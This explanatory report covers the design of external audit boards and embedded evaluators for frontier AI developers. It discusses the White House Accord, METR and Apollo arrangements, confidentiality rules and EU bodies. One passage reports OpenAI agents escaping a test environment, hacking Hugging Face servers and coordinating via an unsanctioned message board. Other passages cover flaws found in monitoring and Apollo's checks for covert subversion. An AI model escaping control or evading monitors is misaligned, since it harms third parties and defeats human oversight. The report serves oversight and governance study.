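# The composition and design of external audit boards for frontier AI developers

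## What an external audit board is, and where AI auditing stands in December 2026

An external audit board is a body outside an AI company that judges the evidence about the company's safety, or supervises the auditors who collect it, and reports its conclusions. As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time) appears to have a full one. However, six American companies agreed with the White House on 3 December to put one element in place by hiring an external auditor by the end of the month. Each now has a few weeks to decide whom to hire, on what terms, and who besides its own directors will see the results.

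### The White House Accord

The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means little more than AI. An executive order issued the same day directs the US government to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

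The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
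- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults repaired;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review pointed out. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to, and quoted academics who doubted that self-policing would be enough.

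The commitments had no dates for two months, until members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and the White House announced a timetable, which Reuters summarised. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each directors' committee is to meet and review compliance with the Accord. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) described these as firm deadlines. The White House's own wording is softer in at least one place, where the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. A company that misses a date still faces no legal consequence.

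A company that waits until each deadline will hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check against, and possibly before the directors who will receive the auditor's reports have met. If they haven't, management would probably choose the auditor that examines its own controls.

### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord does not define a qualified auditor or set a test of independence. Avani Desai argued in a Fortune commentary that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and a customer would struggle to tell them apart. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warned about a firm that helps to design a company's controls and then assesses them. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would benefit her business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies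 for a living* (2026) makes a similar case from inside the trade, and its summary openly gives the motive, which is that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper and less careful competitors. Both pieces come from people with a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the gap they describe is evident in the Accord's one-page text.

How auditors are appointed is also unsettled. The Accord gives the government no part in selecting or approving them, so each company picks and pays its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the fullest proposal so far for an AI audit profession, argues that this arrangement has caused recurring trouble in other industries. (Some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, so they too have a stake in how the field develops.) The paper says that making the fee independent of the result helps,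 but that an auditor may still soften a finding to keep the next contract or access to the company's systems. It called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire them. The announced timetable does not change who pays.

The four layers include no term of service for auditors. A company could keep one auditor for twenty years, or drop it after a single unwelcome report, without breaching the Accord. The Accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so the public may have to rely on the companies' accounts of what the audits found. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a version with confidential passages removed. Under the Accord, even the directors' committee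 has no set procedure for responding to a serious finding.

The companies could fill some of these gaps themselves, since they have agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. State and European laws also impose some duties. For now, though, companies are hiring auditors before the rules are settled, which may never happen.

### Who does what

The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" combines work that needs different people. An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. "Auditor" is the better word for someone who checks claims against a standard. Measuring how well a model can break into a computer network is evaluation, while checking whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires is verification. A full audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, includes both, with deep access to non-public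 information. According to Desai, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and records, and neither background covers the whole job. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period with access to its internal systems. This changes how much the evaluator can see, but the job is still to gather evidence.

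The board judges the evidence, and its members don't need to run any tests themselves. They decide whether the tests support the company's claims, whether the company's objections are sound, and what to tell people outside the company. The argument for separating judging from testing is that an evaluator depends on the developer for access, and often for income, so it may hesitate to deliver bad news alone, whereas a board that depends on the developer for neither can deliver it.

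Board members usually have other jobs and eventually leave the board. A secretariat is the permanent paid staff that prepares their meetings, keeps the records, and follows up on what the company promised to fix. No layer of the Accord provides for a secretariat outside the company.

Auditors also need oversight. A supervisory authority sets standards for audit firms, inspects their work and can take away their right to practise, but it does not rule on whether any particular model is safe. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has supervised the auditors of public companies since the scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues proposed a counterpart for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval. The term "external audit board" covers both a body that judges evidence about developers and one that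 supervises their auditors. A single institution could do both, but the two tasks call for different members and powers.

The Accord's closest equivalent to a supervisor is political. At the signing, Trump spoke of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise", and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the creation of a new body a few days later. In the accounts of the December meeting, administration officials settle dates with the companies but do not vet auditors or inspect audits.

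### How much outside checking exists already

Outsiders check frontier AI developers, but only in limited areas. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) listed METR's tests of dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's studies of deceptive behaviour, and ordinary security certifications. They found little evidence that outsiders were checking developers' overall governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

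Even a serious review can rest on limited access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users or developers, it worked mainly from the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This fits the assessment by Brundage and colleagues, who sorted audits into four levels of assurance and placed the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Both papers are about a year old, and the hiring round of December 2026 will show whether the companies aim for a higher level of assurance.

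### Internal audit and directors' committees

Two of the Accord's layers can be mistaken for an external board. The internal team resembles what other industries call an internal audit function, a unit under a chief audit executive that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls. The unit reports directly to the board of directors so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings. Listed companies and banks routinely have such units, and the discipline goes back to the 1930s. Whether the Accord's internal teams will have the same direct line to the board and the same separation from product staff depends on each company.

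A company can staff internal audit with its own employees, hire a firm to do all of it, or keep a small core and bring in specialists. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a mostly in-house one between 2018 and 2024. Gomez and colleagues compared the options for AI developers and favoured the mixed arrangement. Employees offer continuity, institutional memory (knowledge of past cases, decisions and methods that remains after the people involved have left) and tight security, because sensitive information stays inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and needs to be given sensitive information. The ratings in the comparison are judgements based on auditing standards and published research, not on measured outcomes at AI companies, because there were hardly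 any to measure.

An outsourced internal audit function is not an external board, because it still works for the company and answers to its directors. Brundage and colleagues considered internal audit, on its own, too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The directors' committee has a similar limit, because its members have duties to the company even if they are independent of management. In the Accord's design, every report, including the external auditor's, ends up with someone who is part of the company. An external audit board would be a recipient outside the company.

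### What membership rules have to trade off

Who sits on an external audit board, and for how long, affects its expertise, its institutional memory, and how well it protects confidential information. It is hard to improve all three at once.

Suppose a board must judge a developer's claim that its newest model gives no real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The best-qualified candidate for a vacant seat on the board left that developer's biosecurity team six months ago. She can interpret the test results better than any current member, but she still owns shares in the company, her friends ran the tests, and she may join a competitor next year. The board could reject her, but it would then understand the results less well. If it appointed her for one short term, it would then lose the person who remembers why it accepted the previous year's evidence, and her successor would be one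 more person who has seen material that nobody wants to spread.

Each of the standard remedies eases one part of this problem but tends to worsen another. A cooling-off period temporarily bars people from moving between the reviewing body and the company it reviews. It would keep the candidate out until her loyalties had faded, but by then much of what she knew about the company's systems would be out of date. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, but they concede that the pool of experts is small. As a compromise, they would let recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit led by someone else, and would bar the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the company.

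These rules guard against capture, the drift of a reviewer towards the interests or outlook of those it reviews. Friendship, shared assumptions, hopes of a job, and money can all lead to it. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. Even a firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each if it had no other work. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI might need a higher threshold, or audit firms with plenty of other clients.

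Rotation, the compulsory replacement of members, staff or audit firms after a fixed time, limits how long such ties can grow. However, the board loses experience when members leave, and in this field experience builds up quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a member who serves two years would see six or seven of them. Rotation also increases the number of people who know the secrets. Staggered terms reduce the loss of experience because only part of the board changes at once. On a board of nine with three-year terms and three seats falling vacant each year, six members always have at least a year's experience, provided that nobody leaves early. Staggering does not reduce the number of people who learn the secrets.

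A board can also appoint lay members, chosen because they do not belong to the profession or industry under review. A lay member has no career in AI to protect and may ask questions that specialists have stopped asking. In the pathogen case, though, a lay member would need someone else to explain the evidence, and if the developer explains it, the member's formal independence may be of little use.

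A secretariat reduces the need for long-serving board members, because its staff and files can preserve the board's knowledge when members leave. But long-serving staff are also vulnerable to capture, and their files would hold confidential material from every developer under review. Brundage and colleagues noted that companies sharing an auditor may worry about information passing between them, and a common archive would give them more reason to worry.

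## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company before the White House set its December timetable. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as a first step towards slowing the pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from the non-profit METR had roughly the same access as its own risk staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms of the two arrangements show how much an outside board might learn through such evaluators.

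### METR's team at Anthropic

The six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) listed the exceptions: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

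Few people would object to keeping customer data and lawyers' advice away from evaluators. Whether to withhold details of a model's architecture is a harder question, because they are trade secrets that can also bear on safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, an evaluator would want to know that before judging whether the company could catch the model misbehaving. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it decides for itself when they do.

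METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential passages before publication, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to remove little, since a public complaint would be embarrassing. But readers still can't see the missing passage, so they can't judge who is right.

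The team works under binding agreements and separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material.

METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of a three-tier scheme:

- At the first tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs the company's approval to publish.
- At the second tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge.
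- At the third tier, an evaluator also has employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Newer partners start at a lower tier while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it means that SecureBio's chance of moving up a tier depends on the company whose work it is judging.

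Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Its own arrangements don't yet fully meet the independence requirement. It is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of a separate evaluation partnership, although it thinks government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees to operate.

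David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics also argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic, because the company has close ties to the AI safety movement from which METR emerged. METR's refusal of payment doesn't answer that objection. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but banks do not choose their examiners, and Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

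METR had already reviewed several Anthropic risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it expected Anthropic to revise part of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on its methods and the differences between the two versions. An outside reviewer working this way depends heavily on knowing what to ask for, while the embedded team has access to internal systems and so has a better chance of finding evidence that nobody thought to send.

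### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four "embedded assessors" a defined task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described them as follows:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they process information, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment.
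- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce will look at OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations to see what is missing or could be better.

The tasks differ in how independent they are. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The agreement for its monitoring assessment is preliminary. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a training run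 is badly placed to vouch for it afterwards.

Apollo's pilot has the most public detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will then publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Both will include its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. Accounts of the other three agreements do not give a team size or a length. No public account says what OpenAI pays any of the four evaluators or whether it can reject individual members of their teams. METR's general rule against compensation suggests that it is working without a fee.

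OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported. If someone outside the approved group contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Access is also limited to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

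Apollo also cannot publish what an approved employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it on the record) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could try to verify this from system logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

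This rule has some merit, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that it could later have to defend. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over who speaks and whether their words can appear without other proof. It is most restrictive for facts that leave no written trace, such as a manager telling staff informally to ignore a warning. If OpenAI declined to confirm such a fact, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

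OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not just because the finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. Its position on redactions is therefore fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. The two teams differ more in what they can discover.

### How the arrangements compare with the September pledges

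Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the November arrangements have a very narrow scope and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

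Apollo may answer its four questions better than a team with no fixed agenda would, because it knows what data it needs and has months to examine it. The biggest drawback of such narrow tasks seems to be that if a serious problem lies outside those questions, Apollo may hear of it only from an employee who isn't on the list.

OpenAI has defended the programme partly by saying that this is only the first phase. The company said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. This is compatible with Von Arx's criticism, because an assessor can have deep access to a model's training records and still not know what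 its developers are worried about. OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are much less demanding than what Altman asked for. Mowshowitz, who considers all four organisations credible and welcomes the programme, concluded that it does not meet the September pledge.

After some bargaining, Anthropic has come closer to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, with named exceptions. Reuters had reported earlier in October that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic also argues that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors. Its approach is to let a few people see a lot and publish their reasoned conclusions, which means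 readers have to trust those people.

### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version of this. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

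The result was a 91-page analysis, published on 26 August, of how the agents had worked together through an unsanctioned message board. So three people with good access can produce a lot in under a week on site, though these three did it by keeping to a narrow subject. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The edition from Redwood Research (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the full story from before the attack to the days after it came from OpenAI's own 37-page report, so readers have to rely mostly on the company to judge how well it responded.

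The investigators began by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Such a statement is easy to include and useful, because readers who can't see the redacted passages at least learn whether the investigators thought they mattered. It doesn't help with events outside the period they examined. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The company may dispute that count, but a team of three would need a long time to investigate even a fraction of those incidents.

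METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. The researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report while the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI later told them that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

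The evaluators agreed separate terms for each project, so their rights to tell readers about redactions differed even within the same company and summer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the accusation included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the reports did not identify the material or the recipient.

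The researchers gave their side a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, saying that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that their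 dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carried a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company does not dismiss people for raising them. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They declined to give more detail because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

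Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI had good grounds that it can't properly publish or used a confidentiality rule to remove inconvenient staff. The information at issue and the investigation are both confidential, and the public statements would look much the same in either case.

Even if everyone behaves well, an evaluator's contact at the company has to decide quickly whether each answer falls within the agreed scope. If he is too cautious, the evaluator learns little, and if he is too open, he may lose his job. Written rules would help. At Anthropic, employees can share information with METR's team unless it falls into a named category, so they mainly need to remember the exceptions. At OpenAI, only employees on an approved list may have substantive conversations with Apollo. The list may protect them from an accusation like the one against Korbak, but it also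 lets OpenAI identify likely sources, which would matter to an employee with something unwelcome to report.

### What the evaluators ask for

Evaluators had set out their own terms before either arrangement began. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who have an interest in the terms. They asked for at least five things:

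1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and payment must not depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's directors without a filter, and to publish after a time-limited redaction process.
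4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or otherwise, and funding should continue after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Anthropic gives evaluators better access than OpenAI does. OpenAI has more variety, with four organisations at work while Anthropic has one at its highest tier. Its approved list is hard to reconcile with candid conversations. Accounts of the two arrangements mention neither a direct line from evaluators to directors nor a time limit on redactions. A time limit matters because a company that takes four months to approve a report on a model may have replaced the model by then.

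Anthropic's payments to Accenture don't necessarily break the first condition, which bars only fees that depend on findings. Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face raise a different problem, because Hugging Face has been bought by Nvidia, another signatory of the Accord. Whether or not Nvidia counts as a frontier developer, its subsidiary would see the secrets of a company in the same industry.

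METR made a shorter proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is reasonably open, since Apollo can describe what it could not assess. The arrangement falls short on private interviews because OpenAI knows in advance who will be interviewed.

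### Keeping the secrets

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes rules for protecting developers' information that go well beyond a signed promise. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Only people working on an evaluation can see the model's output.

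Many of the rules deal with ordinary carelessness. A calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room can give away a project. Someone who confirms that METR has no access to one model may reveal something about another by exclusion. Staff should not make sweeping comparisons between developers that draw on private knowledge, and should be wary of betting on prediction markets where they may have inside information. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

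Attackers have also tested the technical defences. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An outside board that held several developers' unpublished evidence would be at least as attractive a target and would need similar protection from the start.

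Secrecy also has drawbacks for the evaluators. If only the people on a project may see its material, their colleagues can't check their reasoning, and the rest of the organisation might not learn from the work. If the six people with access left METR, it could be left with an archive that none of its staff may read. METR can presumably give successors access, but each new reader weakens the separation that made the company willing to share. A permanent secretariat would face the same choice between preserving access and limiting it, on a larger scale.

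The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what this means in practice. To clarify this, researchers who study secure outside access describe it in terms of how much of the model an evaluator can reach, how much technical information comes with it, and how much time there is to use both. They then propose defined levels of access matched to the standard that the code requires.

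This is more useful than a phrase like "employee-like access", which combines all three. Apollo has four months, unreleased models, intermediate versions saved during training and relevant data, but restricted conversations with the people who can explain them. The Hugging Face investigators had six days. A contract that specified each part would let readers see which one limited the findings. It would also let both parties match security to the risk. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model requires fewer precautions than one who reads source code, for whom escorts and company-owned devices may be justified.

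### What is missing above the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters weakens the evaluators' independence. The choice also affects what a company learns, because interpretability researchers will examine the insides of its models while biologists will examine pathogen risks. Someone without a stake in the results should probably decide which risk needs attention first and who is competent to examine it. An outside board could at least keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them, even if the company still provided their workspace and equipment.

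A board could also settle disputes over redactions, which METR sometimes does informally now. In its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) examined five redactions and agreed that publishing the passages would have downsides for Anthropic without adding much to public understanding. It disagreed slightly with the label on one, which Anthropic had justified by public safety alone, because METR thought the redaction also concerned operational security. The review was amicable, and METR had seen enough to form an opinion.

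Other material never reaches that stage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, but the company's report relied substantially on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate exercise covering several developers. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information could appear, and METR then wrote the public version. A board with permission to read both versions could do more than METR, which has a right to complain, or Apollo, which has a right to explain. It could order a passage restored or confirm that the company was right to remove it.

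METR has published five reviews covering parts of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, which gives it some continuity with that company. OpenAI's arrangements offer less. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident left after six days, and their main contact at the company lost his job within weeks of their report. The monitoring pilot ended before anyone outside OpenAI had checked the repairs. If Apollo's team leaves on schedule after four months, its two public reports will remain, but much of the evidence behind them may be accessible only at OpenAI. A secretariat that kept the full reports and a list of promised repairs could tell the next team what to check first.

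## Bodies created or proposed by AI law and research

The European Union has set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who serve fixed terms and advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's arrangement attaches outside experts to a permanent public office in this way. Researchers have also published designs for boards that would license auditors, write their standards, or judge developers' claims about who is in control. This section compares four of these designs, which cover who should sit on a board in more detail than what happens to the board's knowledge when members leave.

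### The EU's scientific panel

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 under Article 68 of the AI Act, and a March 2025 regulation sets out the details. The rules allow up to 60 members, and the Commission recruited 60, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in general-purpose AI, its impacts or a related field such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power. Those requirements leave no obvious room for lay members. The Commission also promised gender balance and a spread of countries, and reserved 80% of the 60 seats for people from the EU or the European Free Trade Association (Iceland,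 Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), which leaves 12 for everyone else. Since most of the leading developers are American, the quota probably excludes some people with recent experience inside those companies, but it may also lead European governments to trust the panel more.

Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the regulation as saying that during this time a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider. The public can read members' declarations of interest. The contract rule is fairly strict. Evaluators usually work under agreements with the developers they test, so it might exclude some of the people who know the newest models best, at least if they signed those agreements personally. But the quoted wording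 covers only the term of office. Someone who left a developer shortly before applying would be subject only to the more general requirement that experts be independent of any AI provider, which is harder to apply to a person whose job has just ended.

The scientific panel can formally warn the AI Office of a systemic risk (roughly, one large enough to affect society as a whole) by adopting a "qualified alert". The regulation sets conditions and a procedure for these alerts and for the panel's requests for help from the AI Office, according to SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). The panel is advisory and leaves any enforcement to others, but its alerts go to an office with a role in enforcing the law, whereas METR's published reviews of Anthropic go to readers who mostly can't act on them.

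The panel was appointed about eight and a half months after applications closed on 14 September 2025. At the pace of major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, a developer would have put out two new models in that time. If every member's term began on the day of appointment, all 60 terms will end in mid-2028. Renewals can prevent a complete turnover, but they give members who want a second term a reason not to annoy the Commission.

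### How much an audit can establish

A board can't be surer of a developer's safety than the audit in front of it allows. Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They differ in what the auditors do and can detect:

- AAL-1, limited assurance: a small team spends a few weeks or months testing one system from outside, reads selected documents and interviews key staff. It can spot dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but it takes most of what the company says on trust.
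- AAL-2, moderate assurance: one or more accredited organisations work for several months. They repeat some of the company's own tests, read its decision records and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. They can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a sophisticated fraud.
- AAL-3, high assurance: several accredited auditors stay for years, with access to every model and authority to examine any decision. They can detect most concealment, including major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. An oversight body reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.
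- AAL-4, very high assurance: separately chosen teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its sites without warning and test hardware for tampering. They work on the assumption that the company has ample resources and is trying to deceive them. Government probably has to take part.

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors first invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods, and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027. AAL-4 borrows from arms control because they think the United States and China might one day need to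 verify an agreement on AI safety.

The levels could be especially useful to lay members. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that a team with three weeks and ordinary access to a model found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A specialist would notice that the team could have missed, for example, an ability that takes skill to bring out, or another model that the company didn't mention. A lay member might take the conclusion to mean that the model was safe, and the label would give them a reason to ask what the team had not been able to check.

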